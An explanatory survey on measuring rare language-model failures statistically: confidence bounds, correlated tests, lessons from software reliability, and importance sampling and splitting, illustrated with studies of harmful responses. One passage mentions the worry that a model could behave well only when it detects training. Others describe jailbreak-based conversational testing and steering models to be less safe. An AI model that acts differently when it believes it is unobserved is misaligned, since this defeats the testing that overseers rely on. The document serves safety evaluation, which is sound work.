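If a model fails once in a million tests on average, a million tests have a 37% chance of producing no failures, a 37% chance of exactly one and a 26% chance of two or more. A million clean tests would therefore be unsurprising for this model. The chance of seeing at least one failure reaches 95% when the expected number is three, which here takes three million tests. The rule of three uses the same calculation to set an upper bound on the failure rate. After n tests with no failures, the 95% upper bound is about 3/n.

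After three million clean tests, a service that answers a billion queries a day could still have up to 1,000 failures a day.

### When some tests fail

The Clopper–Pearson interval extends the same reasoning to any number of failures. With $x$ failures in $n$ tests, the limits of the 95% interval, $p_L$ and $p_U$, solve

$$\sum_{k=x}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p_L^k(1-p_L)^{n-k} = 0.025, \qquad \sum_{k=0}^{x}\binom{n}{k}p_U^k(1-p_U)^{n-k} = 0.025 .$$

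The lower limit is the failure rate at which $x$ or more failures would happen 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the rate at which $x$ or fewer would happen 2.5% of the time. In 50 tests, the interval is 0 to 7.1% with no failures, 0.05% to 10.6% with one, and 3.3% to 21.8% with five.

The interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time for any sample size. The more familiar calculation, the observed rate plus or minus two standard errors, breaks down when testing finds no failures, because it gives zero plus or minus zero.

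With no failures, the upper limit of the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval is about $3.7/n$ instead of $3/n$, because the interval allows a 2.5% chance of error in each direction. Testers who care only about the upper limit can allow the full 5% on that side. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) applies such a one-sided limit to language models that screen for attacks. If one of these filters missed two of 500 attacks, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate would be about 1.3%. *Lumos* (2025), a programming language for specifying tests of language models, includes the Clopper–Pearson method.

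### Correlated tests count for less

All these figures assume independent tests. Suppose one in 1,000 queries in real use always draws a harmful response, and testers pick 100 queries at random and run each one 1,000 times. They collect 100,000 responses, but there is about a 90% chance that none of their 100 queries is a harmful one. If they ran 100,000 different queries once each, they would expect about 100 harmful responses.

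Rewording has a similar effect. If 2,000 prompts consist of 100 requests with 20 wordings each, and the model treats all wordings of a request alike, the set contains only 100 independent tests. With no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3%, not 0.15%. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) lists other links between tests, such as shared users, retrieved documents and earlier turns of a conversation.

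Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a simple model of dependence. Each test fails with probability $p$, but after a failure the next test fails with probability $\lambda$. The chance that $n$ tests all pass is

$$(1-p)\left(1 - \frac{(1-\lambda)p}{1-p}\right)^{n-1} \approx e^{-(1-\lambda)pn}$$

when $p$ is small and $n$ is large. The effective number of tests is therefore roughly $(1-\lambda)n$. If $\lambda$ is 0.9, failures come in runs of ten on average, and ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes 30,000 clean tests instead of 3,000. At $\lambda = 1$, every test repeats the result of the first, and the whole set counts as one test.

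### The limits that software engineers found

Butler and Finelli (1993) applied similar arithmetic to flight software at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their example is a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must be at most one in a billion. A system that just meets this limit runs for about 10 billion hours between failures, so a tester would wait 1.14 million years on average to see one. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

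Fixing faults and extrapolating the improvement doesn't make the method practical. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input was 98% after the first bug fix and 0.08% after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended this trend and calculated that the program would meet the flight requirement after 23 fixes, but that finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. The faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them brings smaller gains. In their data from a command and control system, average time between failures grew 3.7-fold while total testing time grew nearly 12-fold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so failure-free testing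 from before the repair doesn't fully count as evidence about the repaired system.

They also take a Bayesian approach, which starts from an observer's beliefs about the failure rate and updates them with the test results. For an observer who starts with no information, the chance of another $t$ hours without failure after $t_0$ clean hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without one, but only a 9% chance of running another 10,000. To have an even chance of running a billion hours without a failure, it would first need a billion hours of failure-free testing.

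#### Does the same limit apply to language models?

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that work slowly but are quick to test. If a system receives one input a month and testers can check each input in a tenth of a second, testing it against their flight requirement takes only 16 days.

Language models partly fit this exception, because testers can run many copies in parallel. Three million one-hour tasks for an AI agent would take 342 years if run one after another, but 12.5 days on 10,000 copies. Three billion such tasks would still take 34 years on that many copies. Angell and colleagues have collected more than three million responses per model, but from only 313 requests, so their data can't support a one-in-a-million limit on the failure rate across different requests.

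In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a review of the debate after 20 years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) note that cheaper computing makes very long tests possible. The main doubt then becomes whether the test environment and the method of recognising failures can be trusted. If an AI judge misses half of all failures at random, demonstrating a one-in-a-million limit takes six million tests instead of three million. If the judge never recognises a certain kind of failure, more tests don't help. And if one test in 10,000 raises a false alarm, somebody would have to check 300 false alarms in three million tests.

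### Evidence from outside the tests

Because testing alone is so slow, Littlewood and Strigini considered other grounds for confidence, such as a developer's record. If all $n$ of its earlier products met the requirement, an observer with no prior information would put the chance that the next one does at $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten successes that is 92%, still far from near-certainty, and the calculation assumes that the new product resembles the old ones.

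Redundancy is another candidate. If two safeguards each miss one dangerous input in 1,000 and fail independently, both will miss only one in a million. But Littlewood and Strigini report experiments in which separately written programs failed together much more often than independence would imply. Inputs that are hard for one program are often hard for the other, and the same could easily be true of a model's refusals and the filter behind it.

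Under British nuclear guidelines, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000, which forced designers to add separate protection. Aviation guidance set no numerical limit for software errors and relied on good development practice. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding safety level, but warns that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

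Some practitioners took the 1993 papers as a reason to stop using probabilities for software. Littlewood and Strigini disagreed in 2011. They also denied having set any fixed limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system, the budget and the other evidence.

#### Conservative Bayesian inference

Prior evidence can reduce the amount of testing needed, but people rarely know enough to describe their beliefs as a complete probability distribution. With conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, they state only a few beliefs and then find the least favourable distribution that fits them.

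Suppose an assessor is willing to say only that the failure rate is at most $\epsilon$ with probability $\theta$, and wants to know whether it is at most a less strict limit $b$. In the worst case, a good system has a rate of exactly $\epsilon$ and a bad one has a rate just above $b$, where it is hardest to detect. After $n$ clean, independent tests, the probability that the system meets the limit is then at least

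$$\frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-b)^n}.$$

Let $\epsilon$ be one in ten million and $b$ one in a million. An assessor who starts 90% confident needs about 830,000 tests without a failure to become 95% confident that the system meets the limit. Starting at 50% takes 3.3 million tests, slightly more than the rule of three requires. Prior evidence could therefore make most of the testing unnecessary, if it justified starting at 90%. For a language model, it is hard to see what evidence would justify that, because nobody can yet work out the model's failure rate from its design.

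#### When more clean tests lower confidence

The calculation changes if the assessor also doubts that the tests are independent. Salako and Zhao found that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), they found that a record with no failures can sometimes give less confidence than a record with some failures.

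In a simplified example, an assessor is 99% sure that a system fails on average once in 10,000 independent tests. The assessor sees a 1% chance that the system is bad, with a 10% failure rate and tests that all give the same result because the test environment keeps returning it to the same state. After 10,000 clean tests, the probability that the system is bad rises to 2.4%. After 50,000, it is 57%, because a good system should have failed about five times by then, while a bad one has a 90% chance of passing any number of identical tests. A single failure among thousands of passes would have ruled out the bad system.

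Testers who see a suspiciously clean record should therefore check whether the tests really differ from one another and whether the judge can detect a failure. They can check the judge by planting a few known failures.

### Finding faults is not measuring their frequency

Developers often look for failures by choosing the prompts most likely to cause them. Such a search can find a rare failure long before three million random tests would, but it doesn't show how often that failure happens in real use.

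In a classic 1984 study of nine large software products, the IBM researcher Edward Adams found that about a third of the known faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of running time. Zhao calculates that removing 100 of these faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. A count of repaired faults, or of jailbreaks found and fixed, is therefore a poor guide to the remaining failure rate.

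Zhao compares the two kinds of testing to driving lessons and a driving test. An instructor makes the learner repeat difficult manoeuvres, while an examiner wants to know how the learner drives under fairly normal conditions. To estimate a failure rate, testers must sample tasks in proportion to how often they occur in use, or reweight the results to correct for the difference.

The mix of tasks can largely determine a model's overall score. Zhao cites results in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. Its overall score would be 87% if nine in ten real questions resembled the first set, but 59% if nine in ten resembled the second. In another study that Zhao cites, changing only the format of the prompt moved one Llama 2 model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

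Zhao therefore wants each reliability claim to specify the users, the system version, what counts as a failure and the required confidence. In a hypothetical example, a company will accept a customer-service model only if the 95% upper limit on the rate of serious failures is below 2.5% of conversations. The observed rate is 1.8%, but the upper limit is 2.9%, so the model doesn't qualify, even though its true rate may well be low enough. This is a research proposal, and Zhao has not tested the whole approach on a deployed model.

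### Guaranteed bounds for language models

Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, applied Clopper–Pearson intervals to whole conversations. They started from 68 harmful requests, 28 about chemical or biological weapons and 40 about cybercrime. For each request, they generated 100 related but less harmful questions and linked those with similar meanings.

They then defined four ways of drawing a conversation at random. The first picks questions independently and sometimes adds a jailbreak, which is text meant to get around safety training. The second follows links between similar questions, and the third does the same but ends close to the harmful request. The fourth adapts to the model's replies, tending to move towards the harmful request after an answer and away from it after a refusal. They sampled 50 conversations for each combination of request and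 method, and GPT-4o judged whether any response revealed the dangerous information.

The table shows the median lower and upper limits for the cybercrime requests.

| Model | Random questions, some with a jailbreak | Linked questions | Linked, ending near the harmful request | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0–7.1% | 0.1–10.6% | 0.1–10.6% | 0–7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–20.5% | 12.3–37.1% | 19.5–46.7% | 19.5–46.7% |
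| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.1–93.5% | 47.2–75.3% | 54.3–81.3% | 54.3–81.3% |

The lower limits are the informative ones, because fifty conversations are enough to show that DeepSeek-R1 fails often but not that any model fails rarely. Nova Premier's interval of 0–7.1% corresponds to no failures in 50 conversations, the best possible result in this test. Lowering the upper limit to one in a million would take about 3.7 million conversations without a failure for each request and method.

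Each guarantee covers conversations drawn by one of these methods and assumes that GPT-4o's judgements are correct. The method matters a lot for Claude Sonnet 4, whose limits are far higher with adaptive questions than with random ones. Each guarantee also applies to a single interval, so with 272 intervals per model, up to about 14 could miss the true rate even if everything works as intended.

Wang and colleagues also compared their lower limits with ordinary failure rates. For DeepSeek-R1 on cybercrime, the lower limit was more than five percentage points above the failure rate for single questions in 157 of 160 cases. It exceeded the failure rate for a fixed set of multi-turn conversations by that much in only 22. Most of the difference therefore seems to come from testing conversations instead of single questions, and only a little from the statistical method.

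#### A lower bound without sampling error

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) bound the probability that a single fixed prompt produces a harmful response on any one query in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*. They object that earlier work, including the forecasts of Jones and colleagues, gives estimates without guarantees.

Their method treats all possible responses as a tree that branches at every token (a word or piece of a word). The probability of a partial response is the product of the model's token probabilities along its path. Once a partial response is harmful, every continuation counts as harmful too. The total probability of the harmful branches found so far can't exceed the true probability of harm, however much of the tree remains unexplored.

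The full tree is far too large to search, so the method explores the most promising branches first. To choose them, it compares the model's internal activity with the average difference between 64 harmful and 64 harmless example responses. If this comparison guides the search poorly, the method finds fewer harmful branches and gives a weaker bound, but the bound is still valid.

In one experiment, the researchers asked Llama 3.2 3B for the best ways to rob a bank, with a budget of 1,000 tokens. Ordinary sampling produced no harmful responses, and the Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of harm ran from 0 to 10%. At the same randomness setting, the tree search proved that this probability was at least 1.3 in a million. In another experiment, the tree search found a token that ordinary sampling would almost never select, after which the model consistently gave harmful answers.

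Unlike a 95% confidence interval, this bound is certain to hold as long as the judge is right about what is harmful. But it can't show that a model is safe, only that it is dangerous, because the unexplored branches may contain much more harm. It also covers only one prompt at one setting, and Nazeri and colleagues leave distributions of prompts to future work. In the bank robbery example, the true probability could lie anywhere from about one in 750,000 to one in ten. Lowering the upper limit to the lower one by ordinary sampling would take at least 2.8 million responses to that prompt.

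## Can rare failures be measured with fewer samples?

Plain sampling is a slow way to measure rare failures because nearly every sample passes. Statisticians have two methods that need fewer samples. In importance sampling, they draw from a distribution where failures are common, then correct the estimate for the change in distribution. In splitting, they break the rare event into a sequence of more likely events and measure how often each leads to the next. Researchers have recently tried both on language models.

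### Importance sampling

Suppose testers want the per-query harm probability $p$ for one fixed query. Let $\pi(y)$ be the probability that the model gives response $y$, and let $h(y)$ be 1 if the response is harmful and 0 if not. Instead of sampling from the model, the testers sample from some other distribution $\rho$, called the proposal, and give each response the weight $\pi(y)/\rho(y)$:

$$p = \sum_y \pi(y)\,h(y) = \sum_y \rho(y)\,\frac{\pi(y)}{\rho(y)}\,h(y), \qquad \hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(y_i)}{\rho(y_i)}\,h(y_i).$$

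The estimate $\hat p$ is right on average for any proposal that can produce every harmful response the model can.

For example, suppose the model responds harmfully once in 10,000 times and the proposal once in five. If the proposal raises the probability of every harmful response by the same factor, each harmful response has a weight of 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005. In 500 samples the testers find about 100 harmful responses, so the estimated rate is 100 × 0.0005/500 = 0.0001, with a standard error of about 9% of that rate. Plain sampling would need 1.25 million responses for the same precision.

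The ideal proposal would produce only harmful responses, in proportion to how often the model gives them. Every weight would then equal $p$, so a single sample would give $p$ exactly. Building this proposal requires already knowing $p$, so in practice the weights vary and the reduction in sample count is smaller.

### How a poor proposal gives a confident underestimate

Now suppose the same model has two kinds of harmful response, and the proposal is good at producing only one of them.

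| Harmful response | Probability under the model | Probability under the proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instructions | 0.00002 | 0.2 | 0.0001 |
| Instructions inside a story | 0.00008 | 0.00004 | 2 |

The true total is still 0.0001, but 98% of tests with 500 samples contain no harmful story, and their estimates are about 0.00002, five times too low. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.000016 to 0.000024, so the result looks precise. In the other 2% of tests, one harmful story adds 2/500 to the estimate and makes it about 40 times too high. As with model B's rare severe failures, the average over many tests is correct, but almost no single test comes close to it.

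Testers can't tell from the standard error that their sample is missing harmful stories, because they calculate it from the responses they saw. Sampling from this proposal instead of the model itself doubles the number of samples needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful story, from 37,500 to 75,000.

A common safeguard is to draw some of the samples from the original distribution. If a tenth come from there, no weight can exceed 10, which limits how much one sample can inflate the estimate. This doesn't help much with failures the proposal rarely samples, since draws from the original distribution find them no faster than plain sampling would. Testers can also build a second proposal by a different method and compare the two estimates. If they differ by much more than their standard errors, at least one of the proposals is probably missing some failures.

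### Sampling from a less safe variant of the model

Angell and colleagues make a less safe variant of the model under test by steering its internal activations (the numbers it computes between reading a query and writing a response). They use this variant as their proposal, sampling responses from it and calculating how likely the original model was to write each one.

The variant should not be too unsafe, because many of the harmful responses from a variant that complied with everything would be ones that the original hardly ever gives. For each original model, Angell and colleagues compared a range of variants on a tenth of the requests, chose the one closest to the ideal proposal, and used it for every request.

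They checked the method on the 313 harmful requests and five open-weight models from their 10,000-sample study, using those samples as the reference. With 1,000 samples per request from the variant, most estimates agreed with the reference. They report that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, and put the overall saving at 10 to 20 times. With the same number of samples, importance sampling came closer to the reference than plain sampling did.

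However, the reference is unreliable at the lower end of this range. If the harm probability is one in 10,000, there is a 37% chance that 10,000 samples contain no harmful response. A single harmful response is compatible with any probability from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. The comparison also leaves out requests whose reference samples contained no harmful response, which makes the remaining references about 58% too high on average for requests with a harm probability of one in 10,000. The agreement is therefore good evidence for probabilities of one in 1,000 or more, but only rough evidence at one in 10,000.

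#### Five in a trillion

Angell and colleagues also report much smaller probabilities. For a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, they give Phi-4 a harm probability of 5 in a trillion. At that rate, plain sampling would produce one harmful response per 200 billion samples on average. A check with 10,000 samples can't distinguish 5 in a trillion from 1 in 100,000, because it would probably turn up no harmful responses in either case.

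Such a tiny estimate is hard to trust because it means that Phi-4 would almost never give any of the harmful responses the variant produced. Phi-4 may be more likely to give other harmful responses that the variant didn't happen to produce, like the stories in the example above. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the estimate for the same request is exactly zero, yet a reworded version of the request has an estimated harm probability of 14%.

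The experiment with rewordings is more informative than these extreme values. Grok-3, a model from xAI, reworded 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to get around safety training. The estimated harm probability often changed by several powers of ten. Plain sampling on 100 requests, with 100 samples each, also showed large differences between wordings. Llama 3.1 8B gave at least one harmful response to 11% of the requests in their original wording and to 61% in the wording with the highest importance-sampling estimate. The figures rose from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen 2.5 7B. A precise harm probability for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk from the same request in other words.

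#### Sycophancy, invented facts and the method's limits

The method also works for queries that don't ask for anything harmful. Angell and colleagues measured how often two models flattered the user or made up facts, using 20 leading questions for each, including one about the mating habits of the nonexistent "Pacific Tree Octopus". Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was largest for sycophancy, the rarer behaviour.

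This method requires the model's weights, so outside testers can't use it on a model they can reach only through a company's servers.

The judge's mistakes can also distort the estimate more than in plain sampling. Suppose the original model gives a certain harmless refusal ten times as often as the variant does, so the refusal has a weight of 10. If the judge wrongly labels it harmful once in 500 samples, the estimate rises by two percentage points, which is 200 times the one-in-10,000 probability being estimated. It makes sense for people to check the few harmful labels with the largest weights.

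Angell and colleagues describe how to extend the method to long conversations but have not tested the extension. A conversation's weight is the product of the weights of the model's turns, so small differences between the original and the variant compound. If the variant is twice as likely as the original to give each of ten responses, the conversation's weight is about 1/1,000.

### Rare wrong answers in easy mathematics

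Researchers can also use importance sampling to choose the queries. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) measured how often language models fail at school mathematics problems that they nearly always get right. ("Five nines" means 99.999% accuracy, or one failure in 100,000.) They used nine templates and changed the names and numbers to make about 100,000 versions of each. To filter out random slips, they asked for several answers to each problem and counted a failure only when the majority vote was wrong.

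The remaining failures were concentrated on particular inputs. One template involves calculating how many of a juggler's golf or tennis balls are blue from the fraction that are blue. Problems in which that fraction was 2/7 accounted for 82% of the failures on this template by gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. It calculated 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24. On a template about sugar and water, 86% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's errors occurred when the ratio included exactly one cup of water, apparently because the model tried to convert the cup into teaspoons.

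Kim and colleagues find these weak spots automatically with the cross-entropy method. It looks for the proposal distribution with the least mismatch to the ideal one, using cross-entropy to measure the mismatch.

1. Sample problems with every value equally likely, and record which ones the model fails.
2. Calculate how often each name or number appears among the failures, weighting the failures as in importance sampling.
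3. Move the sampling probabilities a tenth of the way towards those frequencies.
4. Repeat for ten rounds, then estimate the failure rate by importance sampling from the final distribution, mixed with some of the original.

The juggling template has 31 possible fractions, so 2/7 starts with a probability of 3.2%. If 2/7 accounts for 82% of the weighted failures in every round, its probability rises to 11% after one round and 55% after ten.

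#### What the method saved

In by far the best case, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template, the method needed 156 times fewer samples than uniform sampling for an equally narrow confidence interval. With a tenth of the samples drawn from the original distribution, the median reduction across 52 settings was just under threefold, and only six settings exceeded tenfold. The reductions were largest when the failures were rare and concentrated on a few values.

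Even these figures may be optimistic, because Kim and colleagues report the best combination of sample sizes for each setting, after excluding combinations whose intervals did not contain the reference value about as often as they should. Testers who don't know the true failure rate would have to choose the sample sizes without a reference value to check against.

Despite the title, the experiments did not measure a failure rate as low as one in 100,000. The lowest nonzero rate was 0.017%, or about 1 in 5,900. When a model never failed on a template, the paper gives an upper limit of 5.3 in a million for the failure rate. That limit assumes a million independent tests, but the team drew its samples from stored answers to about 100,000 problems, so the limit is weaker evidence about new answers than a million independent tests would provide.

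The cross-entropy method also needs some failures to start from, because a round without any leaves the sampling probabilities unchanged. At a failure rate of one in 100,000, ten rounds of 1,000 problems would have only about a 10% chance of finding a failure. The method is therefore more useful for measuring a weakness that appears occasionally than for discovering one that has never appeared.

The estimates distinguish between models that look equally good on an ordinary test. On one template, with 16 answers per vote, the estimated failure rate was 0.025% for gpt-oss-20b, 0.033% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and 0.061% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so all three would score above 99.9%.

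### Estimating probabilities as low as one in a billion

Work on much rarer outputs began with very small models. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) call the general problem low probability estimation. The task is to estimate the chance that a random input leads to a particular output when that chance is too small to measure by random sampling.

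One reason to estimate how likely rare failures are is the worry that a model might look for signs of whether it is in training or in real use, and behave well only in training. To address this, testers could define a very broad distribution that gives every possible real input at least a tiny probability, and estimate how often the model would do something catastrophic on inputs drawn from it.

Wu and Hilton's experiments were far simpler, using models with one, two and four layers and inputs made of independent random tokens, such as hexadecimal characters or fragments of Spanish. They estimated how often a model ranked a particular token as the most likely to come next. To get the true probabilities, they ran about 4.3 billion random inputs through each model for each of eight kinds of input. They then selected tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and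 allowed each method about 65,000 runs of the model per estimate.

Two of the methods use importance sampling, sampling more often from inputs that are likely to produce the target token. One changes the probability of each input token separately, while the other takes a random walk through whole inputs, so it can find combinations of tokens that matter together. The first did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones.

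The paper's main alternative does not require finding any input that makes the model produce the target token. It records the model's activations on $n$ random inputs and splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts. Combining every first part with every second part gives $n^2$ artificial activations, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token. With 65,000 inputs, there are over four billion combinations. The method's weakness is that it assumes the two parts are independent, though uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.

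Both kinds of method beat plain sampling, and importance sampling was more accurate than the alternative. Wu and Hilton still think the alternative is worth developing, because importance sampling probably fails when the triggering input is too hard to find. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input that produces one particular hash is practically impossible, but estimating the probability of that hash is easy because hashes behave like random numbers.

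### Reaching a rare event in stages

Splitting makes the search easier by using near misses. Let $F$ be the rare event, and let $F_1, F_2, \dots, F_{m-1}$ be milder events on the way to it, each including the next. Then

$$P(F) = P(F_1)\,P(F_2 \mid F_1)\cdots P(F \mid F_{m-1}).$$

Testers can split a one-in-a-million event into six steps that each have a probability of one in ten, and can measure each step with a modest sample.

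*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RARETRAP, a system built on this principle. It estimates how often a random prompt makes a model write an extremely long response, or one that repeats itself almost entirely. Such responses waste computing power and money.

1. Draw 1,000 random prompts and measure the length of each response.
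2. Keep the 100 prompts with the longest responses. The shortest of those responses sets the first threshold.
3. Make small random changes to these 100 prompts until there are 900 more. Reject any change that takes the response below the threshold, and keep the previous prompt instead.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new set of 1,000 until at least a tenth of the responses reach the target length.

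In step 3, a further acceptance rule keeps the prompts in proportion to their probability under the original distribution. Without it, the procedure would find bad prompts but could not estimate how common they are. Statisticians call this kind of method sequential Monte Carlo, because it carries a set of random samples through a sequence of distributions.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with high reasoning effort and a target of 20,000 tokens, the thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. In the last set, 33.5% of the responses reached the target, so the estimate is

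$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.335 = 0.000335,$$

or about 1 in 3,000. This took 3,700 prompts. Plain sampling with 3,700 prompts would have found only about one such response.

RARETRAP's advantage over plain sampling grows as failures become rarer. Measuring a one-in-a-billion failure would take about nine stages and 8,200 prompts, if every stage worked. The method helps little with more common failures. For example, one of the models, Nemotron Nano 9B, exceeded the target on an estimated 0.93% of prompts. RARETRAP used 2,800 prompts to get this result, but a plain sample of that size would have contained about 26 failures, enough for a reasonable estimate.

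#### Results for twelve models

Eshra and colleagues tested ten open-weight models on both behaviours and two commercial models on length alone. With the same distribution of prompts, the open-weight models' chance of producing a response of at least 20,000 tokens ranged from 0.13% for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning. The chance was about 0.03% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 1.3% for GPT-5.4. In nearly all of these long responses, GPT-5.4 used its whole token allowance on hidden reasoning and returned no visible text. The commercial models ran at different reasoning settings, so their figures can't be used to rank them.

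These numbers don't measure how often models fail in real use, because RARETRAP builds its prompts from random tokens. It chooses random points in the space where a small language model represents tokens, then takes the token nearest to each point. The resulting 40-token strings may not make sense. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of them.

The measured failure rate also depends heavily on which model supplies the tokens. Nemotron Nano 9B produced an overlong response to 0.93% of prompts when Qwen3-0.6B supplied the tokens, and to 54.5% when Nemotron supplied its own. Eshra and colleagues say that each choice defines a different distribution and therefore a different quantity to measure. Models can be compared fairly only when the choice is the same for all of them.

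#### Where the stages can fail

Eshra and colleagues ran RARETRAP five times in each of four settings and compared the results with plain sampling. In every setting, the average of the five runs fell within the 95% interval from plain sampling. The researchers claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities that these checks cover.

Single runs seem to be less reliable. For Nemotron Nano 9B, the estimated chance of a response reaching 100,000 tokens was 1.5%, higher than the 0.93% for 20,000 tokens. Under the same prompt distribution, the true chance cannot be higher for 100,000 tokens, because any response that long has also reached 20,000. Unless the random mapping from points to prompts changed between the runs, at least one of the estimates must be far from the true value.

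The threshold can also stop changing from one stage to the next. In one test on Qwen3-14B with a less varied set of prompts, two successive thresholds were both 275 tokens, and the paper gives no probability for that setting. Eshra and colleagues warn that ties, such as many responses of the same length, can bias the estimates.

More fundamentally, splitting needs near misses that lead to the failure. Response length meets this requirement because prompts with fairly long responses are often close to prompts with extremely long ones. But if a model behaves normally unless the prompt contains a secret password, the method cannot measure how close other prompts are to causing the failure, so it cannot search toward it gradually. Harmful responses probably fall between these two cases, and RARETRAP has not yet been tried on them.

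Unlike the method of Angell and colleagues, RARETRAP needs only prompts and responses, so outsiders can use it on commercial models.

### Splitting inside the model, and scoring the estimates

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies splitting to the tiny models and random inputs that Wu and Hilton used. The method varies the model's activations instead of its prompts. Each stage keeps the activations for which the target token is closest to being the model's most likely output, copies them, and varies the copies at random. Activations are continuous, so it is easier to make small changes to them than to text, where changing one word can change the model's output a lot.

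The method requires an extra assumption about how ordinary activations are distributed. Parulekar and Liu fit a heavy-tailed distribution to a sample. If this distribution has the wrong shape, the estimate will be wrong too, and some of the extreme activations may not correspond to any real input.

They also changed how to score the estimates. Wu and Hilton had used the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends on the ratio $r$ of the true probability to the estimate:

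$$r - \ln r - 1.$$

An estimate that is ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, compared with 1.4 for one that is ten times too high. That suits a safety test, where underestimates are more dangerous. But an estimate of zero has an infinite loss, and importance sampling returns zero whenever it finds no triggering input. Wu and Hilton avoided infinite losses by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a real tester would not know.

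For a true probability $p$ and an estimate $\hat p$, Parulekar and Liu use

$$p^{\alpha-2}\int_{p}^{\hat p} (t-p)\,(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\,dt .$$

The small number $\varepsilon$ keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The exponent $\alpha$ sets the balance between the penalties for estimating too low and too high. At $\alpha = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0$, the formula is the Itakura–Saito loss. At $\alpha = 1.5$, an estimate ten times too low gives about the same loss as one ten times too high. For any $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$, the true probability has the lowest loss, so deliberately exaggerating an estimate doesn't improve its score.

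The best method depends on $\alpha$. With equal penalties, splitting had the lowest loss on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with Wu and Hilton's method of recombining activations on the two-layer model. With heavier penalties for underestimates, recombining activations had lower loss than splitting because recombining tends to overestimate. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens.

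The choice of method therefore depends on which error the tester considers worse. Someone screening for catastrophic behaviour might accept a biased method that rarely misses a danger, while someone with few people to investigate alarms might prefer splitting. Neither method is precise for an individual token. The spread of the methods' errors from token to token ranged from a factor of 4 to a factor of more than 1,000 (0.6 to 3.1 powers of ten).

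### How rare an event has each method been checked on?

The table compares the methods by what they measure and by the rarest probability that their developers could compare with a direct count.

| Work | What is random | Access needed | Event measured | Rarest level checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Response to a fixed prompt | Model weights | Response that a judge calls harmful | About 1 in 10,000, roughly |
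| Kim and colleagues | Details of a maths problem, and the answers | Responses only | Majority of several answers is wrong | About 1 in 5,900 |
| Wu and Hilton | Prompt of independent tokens | Model weights | One token is the model's first choice | About 1 in a billion |
| Parulekar and Liu | Prompt of independent tokens | Model weights | One token is the model's first choice | About 1 in a billion |
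| Eshra and colleagues | Prompt from an artificial distribution | Responses only | Overlong or repetitive response | No rarer than 1 in 4,300 |

Estimates of one-in-a-billion probabilities have been checked only on models far smaller than any chatbot. As Parulekar and Liu point out, even 4.3 billion samples contain only about four occurrences of such an event, so the probability treated as true in these checks has a standard error of about 48%. For full responses from useful models, the methods have been checked only down to probabilities of around one in several thousand. A tester who uses them to estimate a one-in-a-million risk is relying on them well outside the range where anyone has shown that they work.

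Better checks are feasible. Ten failures in a plain sample determine a rate to within a factor of about two, so checking an estimate of one in a million takes around ten million samples. If Angell and colleagues had sampled all three million of their responses per model from a single request, they could have checked an estimate of 1 in 300,000 with the same precision.

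## What do tail estimates miss about real use?

Even if testers solve the sampling problem and precisely measure a failure rate of one in 100,000, that number describes only one judge's decisions about one model's responses to one set of queries. The judge may be wrong, users may send different queries, and the model may behave differently in real use.

### When most of the flags are false

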